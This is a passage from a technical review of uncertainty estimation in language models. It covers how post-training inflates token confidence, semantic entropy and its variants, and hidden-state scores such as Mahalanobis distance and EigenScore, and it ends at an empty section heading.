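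Developers usually limit the push by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty is a constant, β, times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution has moved from the starting model's. The odds of A against B that maximize the penalized reward are the starting odds multiplied by exp(0.4/β), where 0.4 is the difference in average reward between the two answers. If the starting model gives A a calibrated probability of 0.7, the optimal probability is 0.78 for β = 1, 0.89 for β = 1/3 and 0.99 for β = 0.1. A larger β keeps the probability closer to 0.7, but any finite β leaves it above 0.7.

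The same arithmetic may explain why a single correction worked so well for Kadavath and colleagues. With β = 1/3, dividing the logits by 2.5 brings the 0.89 back to 0.69. For an answer with a true probability of 0.9, the same division gives 0.86. This is only an illustration, because real training has many more outputs and often stops before the optimum.

### Grading that favours guessing

Post-training could teach a model to reply "I don't know" when its best answer is doubtful, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading discourages this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, may give some. When a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both score 0, any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score. For example, guessing someone's birthday at random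 has an expected score of 1/365.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.75, the deduction is 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) With the 3-point deduction, an answer with a 70 percent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model scores better by abstaining.

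The argument is convincing about incentives, but the survey covers how benchmarks award points, not how developers train models, so the link between the two is an inference. The remedy would also leave much of the token-probability problem unsolved. Even with a deduction, the average score is linear in the output probabilities, so the best policy still puts all its probability on one output, either the answer or "I don't know". A model trained this way might abstain when it should and still give token probabilities near 1 whenever it answers.

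*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that developers seldom measure calibration and so seldom protect it. It also points to the chat format, in addition to reward, as a possible cause of some of the overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models are much more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when a user supplies the same answer.

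### Which stage of training does the damage?

Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example replies and still uses log loss. Many developers then apply direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones. A third stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewards the model when a program confirms that its final answer is right. If the objective explains the miscalibration, SFT should do little harm to calibration, and DPO and RLVR should do more.

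Nakkiran and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model with a version given supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and another given SFT followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). They defined confidence as the share of 50 sampled answers that agreed in meaning, rather than as a token probability. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better. Each version builds on the one before, so the comparison isolates the effect of each training step fairly well, but it covers only one model family.

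*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows Mistral and Llama models through successive training stages, ending with RLVR. Token probabilities became sharper at every stage, and the number of confident errors grew by up to 13.7 times. For the Llama model, the entropy of the first token fell by only about 10%, from 2.150 after DPO to 1.936 after RLVR, though the paper calls this a steep collapse. First-token entropy partly reflects how a reply begins, so a model that always opens with the same phrase will have a low value whether or not it can answer the question.

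Two other papers studied reinforcement learning on its own. Both used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), GRPO improved a base model's accuracy more than SFT did but left the model overconfident, while SFT gave much better calibration, even on data unlike the training set. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) applied GRPO to Qwen3-8B, an already post-trained model. Average confidence rose during the run, and a measure of calibration error called PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Most of the error was therefore present before the run, and the size of the increase is uncertain because the competition has only 30 problems, even with eight samples for each.

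These results fit the argument about objectives, though the models were mostly small. The loss of calibration isn't necessarily permanent. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), further fine-tuning designed to improve calibration reduced a DPO-trained model's ECE on one task from 0.195 to 0.024.

### Twenty models on scientific questions

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, repeated OpenAI's letter test on a much wider range of models. They tested 20 base, instruction-tuned and reasoning configurations of open-weight models from developers including Meta, Mistral, Qwen, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. They used questions from four multiple-choice sets, ranging from MMLU to GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. Each prompt contained three worked examples, and the software forced the final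 answer to be one of the letters A to D.

Instruction tuning made ECE worse in most model families. In many cases, the tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter for almost every question, whether or not it was right. Müller and colleagues call this polarisation, and distinguish it from ordinary overconfidence, in which scores are too high but still vary. Mistral's instruction-tuned models were an exception. ECE was also higher on questions that need several steps of reasoning than on questions that need factual recall.

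Calibration varied by developer among reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral settled on an option early in their reasoning, and their letter probabilities were as polarised as those of instruction-tuned models. DeepSeek's R1 models and Qwen3 compared several options in their reasoning, and their probabilities stayed spread across the options. Their calibration was about as good as that of the base models, or better. They also wrote more than the gpt-oss models when they later answered GPQA questions at length. Qwen3's reasoning model averaged 6,827 tokens per response and the two DeepSeek models 4,300 and 5,251, compared with 1,754 and 2,838 for the two gpt-oss models.

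Müller and colleagues suspect differences in training, but they compared finished models whose developers disclose little about how they made them. Model family, training data, reasoning style and the amount of reinforcement learning all vary together, so the study can't show which matters. Both R1 models in the test were Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning text from the full R1, with no reinforcement learning at that stage. The log loss used in that fine-tuning might be enough to explain their calibration, whether or not weighing several options helped.

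The Magistral result is weaker evidence than the others. The model often kept reasoning without reaching an answer, so the researchers cut it off at 4,096 tokens and appended an instruction to respond with one letter. Its probabilities after this forced ending may differ from those it would give after finishing on its own.

A second experiment compared four scoring methods on 685,000 long answers. It used only 12 of the models, all instruction-tuned or reasoning models, and drew 250 questions from each of eight sets. For multiple-choice questions, the models judged each option separately, ten times over. The results were as follows:

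| Method | How it works | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | The model states a probability | A few high values dominated, mostly unrelated to accuracy |
| P(True) | Probability that the model gives to "true" when asked about its answer | Many models gave values near 1, right or wrong |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Multiplies token scores that discount rewording | Near 0 for long answers |
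| Answer consistency | Share of the other samples that reach the same conclusion | Accuracy rose with agreement |

P(True) is a token probability, so polarisation affects it directly. This was a poor test of claim-conditioned probability, because Fadeeva and colleagues designed it for single claims, and over hundreds of tokens it shrinks like any sequence probability.

Answer consistency may also be less well calibrated than the main comparison suggests. That comparison uses the correlation between each bin's confidence and its accuracy, which would be 1 even if every confidence were 0.2 too high. Nakkiran and colleagues measured the gap between confidence and accuracy, and found many instruction-tuned models overconfident even when confidence came from agreement among samples. The tasks also differ, since one requires a separate yes-or-no judgement on each option and the other requires choosing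 an answer.

Müller and colleagues also argue that rescaling can't repair polarised scores. They didn't test this, and it doesn't follow from the polarisation alone. Scores of 0.99 and 0.9999 look equally certain on a plot, but if answers scored 0.9999 are right more often, the order of the scores still carries information. Kadavath and colleagues' repair worked on RLHF models from 2022, and heavier training may leave less of this information to recover.

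### Certainty after a chain of thought

A chain of thought, the working that a model writes before its answer, creates a separate problem because the answer's probability is conditional on that particular chain. Suppose the reasoning ends with "so the total is 12". The model then copies this conclusion into its answer, giving "12" a probability of 0.99. Another run might reason differently and give "15" a probability of 0.99.

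The probability that the model reaches an answer by any route is the marginal probability:

P(answer | question) = sum over chains of P(chain | question) × P(answer | chain, question).

If 60 percent of a model's reasoning chains conclude 12 and 40 percent conclude 15, the marginal probability of 12 is about 0.6, but its token probability is near 1 after a chain that concludes 12 and near 0 after one that concludes 15. The marginal probability can't be computed exactly because there are far too many possible chains to sum over.

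This also limits what reinforcement learning can do for calibration. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* measured how often the decision token had a probability above 0.99 in reasoning chains sampled before any reinforcement learning, and concluded that the chains varied too little in confidence. Training can reinforce only what the model already produces, so it had few cautious answers to reward. The DeepSeek and Qwen3 results show that some chains do end with more than one option still open.

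### Approximating the marginal probability from one chain

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, try to estimate the marginal probability without generating more chains. Their method, UQAC, relies on attention weights, the numbers that control how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. It has four steps:

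1. Start from the answer tokens and find up to three earlier tokens that receive the most attention, using the 16 attention heads with the most concentrated weights. The method reduces the weights of the ten nearest tokens, because models attend heavily to recent text whatever it means.
2. Repeat the search from those tokens, working backwards until it finds no new tokens in the reasoning.
3. Keep at most ten of the collected tokens, choosing those whose final-layer vectors most resemble those of the answer.
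4. Replace one kept token at a time with any alternative that had a probability above 0.01. Compute the joint probability of the kept tokens and the answer for each version, and add the results.

The sum has about seven terms on average. The model can evaluate them in parallel, but it must sample each new chain token by token.

Li and colleagues tested nine models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (harder mathematics problems) and BBH (a set of reasoning tasks). The table shows averages over the models.

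| Confidence score | ECE: GSM8K | MATH | BBH | AUROC: GSM8K | MATH | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability given one chain | 0.484 | 0.437 | 0.381 | 0.607 | 0.739 | 0.661 |
| UQAC without step 4 | 0.280 | 0.216 | 0.221 | 0.607 | 0.680 | 0.651 |
| Full UQAC | 0.336 | 0.258 | 0.242 | 0.613 | 0.695 | 0.667 |
| Agreement among five sampled chains | 0.289 | 0.158 | 0.316 | 0.664 | 0.795 | 0.795 |

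UQAC cuts ECE substantially, but the test made this easier. Li and colleagues balanced the data so that half the answers were right, so a constant score of 0.5 would have had an ECE of 0. The answer's probability given one reasoning chain is near 1, so its ECE is close to 0.5, the worst a constant score could get. Multiplying it by the probabilities of up to ten more tokens lowers the score towards 0.5, which alone would reduce ECE. UQAC hardly improved the ranking of answers on GSM8K and BBH, and made it worse on MATH.

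Step 4, the only step that sums over alternatives, slightly improved the ranking but raised ECE on all three sets. It changes one token and keeps the rest, so it never reaches a solution that takes a different approach from the start. UQAC is better understood as a way to lower inflated probabilities than as a close estimate of the marginal. Sampling five chains estimates the marginal directly and ranked answers better on all three sets, but it requires much more computation.

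Even an exact marginal probability might not be calibrated. When Nakkiran and colleagues let base models reason before answering mathematics questions, the samples agreed too little. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. This agrees with their theory, because a model that must work out an answer can't predict beforehand how often it will reach it. The Qwen2.5 base models that could more easily learn to predict their own spread of answers from the question alone were also better calibrated.

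## Does measuring uncertainty over meanings instead of wordings help?

Two samples that give the same answer rarely match word for word, so checking whether a model's samples agree requires comparing their meanings. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, the best-known score of this kind, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested a revised version. Semantic entropy usually ranks errors better than an entropy over strings, but its lead over other methods varies a lot between experiments. Good ranking does not guarantee that a model's distribution over meanings is calibrated, which depends largely on the model's training.

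### From samples to a score

The method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Sort the answers into groups that share a meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that neither could be true while the other was false.
3. Estimate the probability P(C) of each group C, and take the entropy, −Σ P(C) log P(C), over all the groups.

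A separate model determines whether one answer entails another. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to classify pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Farquhar and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to do this in most of their tests. The model receives each answer together with the question, because an answer such as "Canberra" is not a claim on its own. To reduce the number of comparisons, the software compares each new answer with only the first member of each group, and starts a new group if none matches.

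The discrete form of the score estimates each group's probability as its share of the samples. Suppose six of ten samples answer "Canberra", three "Sydney" and one "Melbourne". The entropy is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1), or 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. This form needs no logprobs, so it works as a black-box method.

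The likelihood-weighted form adds up the probabilities of the sampled strings in each group and divides by the total for all groups. Say the samples include two wordings of "Canberra" with length-normalised probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, one of "Sydney" with 0.5 and one of "Melbourne" with 0.2. These add up to 2.2 rather than 1, so dividing by the total gives the groups probabilities of 0.68, 0.23 and 0.09. The entropy is 0.82. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two forms performed about equally well, so logprobs seem to add little once ten samples are available.

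In its last step, the 2023 version averaged −log P(C) over the groups with equal weights, whereas the 2024 version weights each group by its probability. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 over the three strings but only 0.33 over the two meanings. If the samples include both meanings, the 2023 version gives 1.20 and the 2024 version gives 0.33. Kuhn and colleagues called their estimator unbiased, but equal weights let a rare meaning count as much as a common one. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) also criticised the original for lacking a proper theoretical grounding, and derived new estimators from the theory of uncertainty in classification.

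### How well does it rank errors?

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT base models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. With the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, a set of questions about a supplied passage. Counting the groups of answers with the same meaning gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, ten samples fell into 3.89 groups on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right, so most of the signal there came from the number of different meanings.

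Farquhar and colleagues ran a larger test with six chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, all released in 2023. They drew 400 questions from each of five sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and elementary mathematics. They withheld supporting passages and asked for one-sentence answers. Besides the ten samples for each question, each model wrote one answer at low temperature, a setting that favours likely tokens. GPT-4 graded that answer against a reference.

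Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and dataset. Entropy over strings averaged 0.691, and a logistic regression on the final hidden states averaged 0.687. P(True) averaged 0.698, even though its prompt included the sampled answers and a few examples with correct verdicts. Farquhar and colleagues noted that P(True) seemed to improve with model size and might become more competitive for very capable models.

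A second experiment the same year found a smaller advantage. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used the same five datasets and also drew ten samples per question. For Llama 2 70B Chat, plain semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.70, against 0.77 for P(True), which did better on four of the five datasets. In the earlier experiment, semantic entropy had stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. Kossen and Gal worked on both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the lower score. Nikitin and colleagues judged entailment with DeBERTa, where the earlier experiment used GPT-3.5, and graded the answers with a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B. Either change could have lowered the result, which suggests that a published AUROC for semantic entropy depends on the whole experimental set-up as well as the formula.

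### Replacing all-or-nothing groups

Semantic entropy treats two answers as either the same or entirely different. In an example from Nikitin and colleagues, it would put "apple", "granny smith" and "house" into three equally distant groups. They attribute its weaker results to cases like this, where answers are similar but not equivalent.

Their own method, kernel language entropy, replaces the groups with a matrix of similarities between answers, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1. The score is the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues. For two equally weighted answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, so the score is 0.69 for unrelated answers (s = 0), 0.56 for s = 0.5 and 0 for identical answers (s = 1). Semantic entropy is the special case in which similarity is 1 within groups and 0 between them. The best variant, which requires no token probabilities,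 averaged 0.79 for Llama 2 70B Chat.

Semantic nearest-neighbour entropy, from *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025), also drops the groups. For each answer, it uses a smooth version of the maximum to combine the similarities to the other answers, so that close neighbours count most. An answer with no close neighbours raises the uncertainty estimate. With a suitably simple similarity measure, the formula reduces to discrete semantic entropy.

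These scores depend on more than the probability of each meaning. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) doesn't count either as an explicit estimator of semantic entropy, because neither estimates the entropy of a true distribution over meanings. Better ranking with such a score is therefore not evidence of a better estimate of that distribution.

*Semantic Density* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2024) scores each answer separately. Semantic entropy gives one score per question, so "Canberra" and "Sydney" get the same uncertainty score if both come from the same ten samples. Semantic density averages an answer's similarity to the sampled answers, weighting each sample by its probability. An equivalent sample counts as 1, an unrelated one as 0.5 and a contradictory one as 0. In the version that uses sample counts instead of probabilities, the split of 6, 3 and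 1 gives "Canberra" 0.6, "Sydney" 0.3 and "Melbourne" 0.1.

Semantic density had the highest AUROC in 26 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. Semantic entropy had a lower AUROC than the length-normalised likelihood of the individual answer in 27 of the 28. The test's design made this likely, because Qiu and Miikkulainen graded up to ten different answers to each question, and semantic entropy gives all of them the same score, so it can't separate the right ones from the wrong ones. They also generated the answers by searching for diverse, high-probability strings, whereas semantic entropy assumes random samples. The result is a good reason not to use semantic entropy to choose among several answers to one question, but it is much weaker evidence against using it to decide which questions to trust a model on.

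### Is the distribution over meanings calibrated?

Kuhn and colleagues reported AUROC but not calibration, arguing that a Brier score would require the total probability of every possible wording of the right answer. Samples can approximate that total, though nobody can compute it exactly. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A model is semantically calibrated if the share of samples in the largest group of answers with the same meaning matches how often that group's answer is right. For example, among questions where the largest group has 70 percent of the samples, its answer should be right 70 percent of the time.

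The choice of temperature shows why ranking and calibration need separate tests. Kuhn and colleagues obtained their best AUROC at a temperature of 0.5, which balanced accuracy against variety. But sampling at 0.5 makes likely tokens even more likely, so the share of samples with a given meaning no longer estimates the probability the model originally assigned to that meaning.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a few words or a full sentence. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. A weak base model can therefore be calibrated if its samples disagree as often as its low accuracy warrants. In the multiple-choice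 tests of Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, letter probabilities were better calibrated in larger models.

Their theory ties this calibration to log loss and to the model's ability to predict the distribution of its own answers before it generates the first token. A developer can test that ability without knowing any right answers by training a small add-on to the model to predict this distribution from the question alone, using the model's sampled answers as the target.

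Calibration may fail when either condition is missing, as it did for many instruction-tuned models and for base models that reasoned about mathematics. The theory also applies only to questions like those in the training data, and questions about common misconceptions break this condition. Nakkiran and colleagues expect models to be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of such questions, but they didn't test this prediction.

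Agreement on short questions also doesn't guarantee calibration on other tasks. In *Task-Aware Calibration*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) mapped free-form replies to the outcomes that matter for a task, such as a rating or a choice between calling a tool, asking for more information and abstaining. The resulting distributions were miscalibrated on many tasks. Their calibration condition is stricter than Nakkiran and colleagues' because it covers the probabilities of all outcomes, not just the most likely one. Correcting the distribution before choosing an output consistently improved the choices.

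Tomov and colleagues also argue that calibration doesn't help spot individual errors. They are right about ranking, since even a score that is the same for every answer can be calibrated, but a system that applies a fixed cutoff still needs calibrated scores.

Semantic entropy isn't a probability of error, even when the distribution over meanings is calibrated. If ten answers split by meaning into groups of 6 and 4, or of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the largest share is 0.6 both times, so calibration gives the most common meaning the same 0.4 probability of being wrong. The entropies, however, are 0.67 and 1.23. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares 24 methods and lists semantic entropy, kernel language entropy and the nearest-neighbour version among those that don't directly produce a confidence between 0 and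 1.

The choice of scale can change the confidence a great deal. For the split of 6, 3 and 1, dividing the entropy by log 10, its maximum for ten samples, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a confidence of 0.61. Dividing by log 3, the maximum for three groups, gives 0.18. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a scale based on the number of groups, tested with seven open-weight models. The mean Brier score was 0.13 on TriviaQA and 0.22 on Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries. One model scored 0.258 on Natural Questions, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would get.

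Cao and colleagues' own method keeps the groups but replaces the entropy with a token probability. It turns each group into an option in a multiple-choice question, adds "None of the above", and takes the probability that the model gives to the letter of the answer under test. This method had a lower Brier score than the scaled entropy in all 14 combinations of model and dataset. Grouping by meaning still helped here. Listing the raw samples as options without grouping them lowered AUROC for every model, for example from 0.850 to 0.741 for Qwen2.5-32B on Natural Questions.

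### When every sample repeats the same error

If all ten samples state the same falsehood, they form one group and the entropy is zero, just as it would be if all ten gave the same correct answer. Kernel language entropy and the nearest-neighbour version have the same weakness because they also measure differences among the samples.

Errors of this kind limit the highest AUROC a method can reach. Suppose the samples agree completely for 20 percent of a model's wrong answers and 60 percent of its right ones. Even if every other wrong answer ranked as more uncertain than every right one, the AUROC would be only 0.86. Post-training may lower this limit if it concentrates a model's probability on one answer, because the model's errors would then be more consistent.

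Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. For instance, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a different one, KRAS G12D. They explicitly exclude consistent errors, arguing that learned falsehoods, systematic reasoning failures and deliberate deception have other causes and need other remedies.

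They also argue that confabulations must be a major share of all errors, because semantic entropy outperformed the regression on hidden states, which could in principle detect consistent errors too. This is suggestive, but the regression may have performed worse because it was a simple classifier with 400 training questions per dataset. The comparison doesn't measure how many errors were consistent. Low semantic entropy means only that the model's answer is stable, though a high value is a useful warning.

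### Mistakes in grouping

An entailment judge can split one meaning into two groups, which raises the entropy, or merge two meanings, which hides a disagreement. Kuhn and colleagues checked DeBERTa against 300 hand-labelled short answers on general subjects and found it 92.7 percent accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5 percent on CoQA. Cao and colleagues warn that such models may miss fine distinctions or fail on text unlike their training data. Technical answers often depend on a small detail, such as the one letter that distinguishes the names of the two mutations above.

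Sometimes the right grouping depends on what the user wants to know. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some sampled answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the method put them in two groups and flagged a correct answer as a probable confabulation.

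A looser rule would fix this case. For their tests on biographies, Farquhar and colleagues merged two answers if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. Under this rule, "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", which contradict each other. The software compares new answers only with a group's first member, so the grouping depends on their order. All three answers end up together if "1998" comes first, but the two full dates stay apart if either of them comes first.

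### Few samples and long answers

A small sample often misses rare meanings, which makes the estimated entropy too low on average. If the true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the true entropy is 0.90, but the discrete estimate from ten samples averages 0.78. The rarest meaning doesn't appear in 35 percent of such runs. With four samples, the estimate can take only five values, from 0 when all agree to 1.39 when all differ, so many questions will tie.

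Ranking can still work despite some of this error. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples were often enough, and the AUROC of semantic density fell only slightly with four. An application that treats the group shares as probabilities needs more samples, which multiplies the computation needed to generate text.

Long answers need a different procedure, because two accurate biographies of the same person may mention different facts and so not entail each other. Regenerating one sentence at a time doesn't solve this, because Farquhar and colleagues found that a new sentence might describe the person's family where the original described their profession.

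They instead had GPT-4 split each biography into factual claims and write, for each claim, six questions it might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and they computed the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. A claim's score was the average entropy over its six questions. If more than half of the answers to a question contained phrases such as "unknown" or "not available", they set the uncertainty to its maximum.

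The test covered 150 claims about 21 little-known people, of which 45 were false. The method had a higher AUROC than both a version of P(True) and asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. P(True) was slightly more accurate once the system rejected the most doubtful 20 percent of claims. Farquhar and colleagues traced most of the method's errors to the question-writing step, where GPT-4 sometimes missed the obvious point of a claim.

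## What can the geometry of embeddings and hidden states reveal without training on errors?

Semantic entropy needs a second model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. Hidden states can remove that need, because the language model has already turned each text into a vector, and texts with similar content tend to have similar vectors. Several methods compute an uncertainty score directly from these vectors, without any answers marked right or wrong. They measure how far an input lies from familiar data, how widely sampled answers scatter, or how a hidden state changes from layer to layer. Some of these scores have distinguished wrong answers from right ones very well in one experiment but performed close to chance in another.

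### Distance from familiar data

To measure unfamiliarity, a developer runs a set of familiar texts through the model and records one hidden state for each. The developer then computes their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the vectors vary in each direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new hidden state h is

MD(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

Some authors take the square root, which doesn't change the ranking. Kang and colleagues credit the method to Lee and colleagues (2018) and note that it treats the familiar hidden states as draws from a Gaussian distribution.

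The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar data vary little. Suppose hidden states had only two entries, uncorrelated, with means of 0 and variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 16.

A text can also be far from the mean for dull reasons, such as unusual length or formatting. The relative Mahalanobis distance, from Ren and colleagues, subtracts the distance to a background distribution with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, which the developer fits to a broad mixture of text:

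RMD(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) − (h − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (h − μ₀).

Suppose both distributions have a mean of 0. The familiar data have a variance of 1 in both directions, while the background has variances of 1 and 9. The point (4, 0) has a plain distance of 16 and a relative distance of 16 − 16 = 0. The point (0, 3) has a plain distance of 9 and a relative distance of 9 − 1 = 8. The subtraction reverses their order because an extreme value in the first direction is as unusual in the background as in the familiar data. If both distributions are Gaussian, the relative distance is, up to a constant, twice the logarithm of the ratio of h's likelihood under the background to its likelihood under the familiar data.

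### An unfamiliar input is not a wrong answer

A sum in an odd format may lie far from the mean and still be easy to solve. A question about an obscure person's birthday looks like thousands of other birthday questions, but the model may well get it wrong. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, of which 100 are unfamiliar. If it errs on 60 percent of the unfamiliar questions and 20 percent of the others, its risk of error is three times as high on unfamiliar questions. Yet 180 of the 240 errors are on familiar questions, and a perfect detector of unfamiliarity would have an AUROC of only 0.60 for predicting errors.

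*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* provides evidence against distance scores. It compared 46 scores on three chat models from the Mistral and Llama 2 families, using four tasks: staying faithful to a supplied document, writing short factual answers, writing long ones, and declining questions about things that don't exist. The plain and relative distances were each among the worst five scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, and a variant with a more robust covariance estimate was among them in 7. The paper's explanation is that a hallucinated answer still comes from the same model, so its hidden state need not be unusual. Another possible reason is that errors counted as familiar too, since the reference data were 1,000 examples of the same task and presumably included many that the models got wrong.

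Distance scores have done better with text classifiers. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) found that Mahalanobis distance was the most reliable choice across languages and metrics, although older outlier detectors often ranked errors better. Classifiers are probably an easier case because they choose from a fixed list of labels and their hidden states tend to form a cluster for each label. An input that falls between clusters is therefore both unusual and hard to classify.

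The most favourable results come from a test of agents that click on screenshots. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 scores on four open-weight models and four datasets, and found that hidden-state scores were the steadiest family. Their average AUROC was 0.008 higher on models specialised in clicking than on general models, while attention-based scores were 0.015 lower and verbalised confidence was 0.037 lower. Two of the five hidden-state scores are trained probes, and these usually performed best. Relative Mahalanobis distance was close behind, with an average AUROC of 0.80 over the 16 combinations of model and dataset, and it beat the best likelihood score in 14 of them.

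Plain Mahalanobis distance failed in the same test. On one dataset of professional software, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it had an AUROC of 0.386, so wrong clicks tended to lie closer to the mean than right ones. Relative Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.859. The weak methods in the family lower its average AUROC so much that the family ranked first in only one of the 16 combinations.

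Kumar and colleagues may have used correctness labels, which could explain why their result differs from the text benchmark. Their formula marks the mean and covariance with a plus sign, which suggests that they fitted both to correct clicks only. If so, subtracting the background distance would turn the score into a simple classifier that compares correct clicks with clicks in general, and it would no longer measure unfamiliarity. The result is good evidence that hidden states contain information about errors, but weaker evidence that a developer can extract it without knowing which answers were right.

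### Spread among sampled answers

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, proposed EigenScore, which applies the idea behind semantic entropy to vectors. It samples K answers to one question, takes an embedding of each from the model's own hidden states, and measures how much the embeddings differ:

EigenScore = (1/K) log det(Σ + αI) = (1/K) Σᵢ log λᵢ.

Here Σ is a K-by-K matrix of covariances between the answers' embeddings, I is the identity matrix, and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of Σ + αI. The constant α, set to 0.001, keeps the determinant above zero.

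Two answers can be pictured as arrows of length 1 that start at the same point. Ignoring α, the determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram that the arrows span. If the arrows are about 8 degrees apart, the parallelogram is thin and the score is −1.91. At 60 degrees the score is −0.14. Identical answers span no area, so the logarithm would be minus infinity without α. With α, the score is −3.11. For ten answers, a ten-dimensional volume replaces the area. For Gaussian data the log-determinant also determines the entropy, so EigenScore is a continuous analogue of semantic entropy that doesn't require an entailment judge.

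Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from two LLaMA models and one OPT model. EigenScore had a higher AUROC than four simpler scores with every model on CoQA, Natural Questions and SQuAD (another set of questions about supplied passages). Its largest lead was on SQuAD with OPT, where its AUROC was 0.817, compared with 0.728 for word overlap among the samples. On TriviaQA, perplexity did better than EigenScore with all three models, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the answers being only one or two words long.

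Ten samples that repeat the same error have nearly identical embeddings, so EigenScore, like semantic entropy, misses the error. Chen and colleagues suspect that extreme activations make the model repeat itself too confidently, so they clip activations in the second-to-last layer that fall in the top or bottom 0.2 percent of each neuron's recent values. Clipping raised EigenScore's AUROC by 0.006 to 0.012 in four tests. This gain is small, and it may not come from detecting repeated errors, because an AUROC over all answers doesn't isolate them.

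A test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, is more directly relevant. EigenScore classified 77 to 81 percent of the answers correctly, compared with 70 to 76 percent for perplexity. However, the researchers prompted the model with material from the same benchmark and used the thresholds that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

Two later methods measure spread within a single answer, so they don't require sampling several. LLM-Check, as *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, applies a similar log-determinant to the hidden states of one answer's tokens. *D-Score* (2026) compares the largest singular value of those hidden states with the others, which indicates roughly how many dimensions they occupy. Unlike spread across sampled answers, this spread arises because the words in a sentence differ,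 so only experiments can establish whether more of it goes with more errors. *D-Score* also targets only unsupported claims that the model internally represents as doubtful, which excludes falsehoods it represents as true.

### How layers settle on a token

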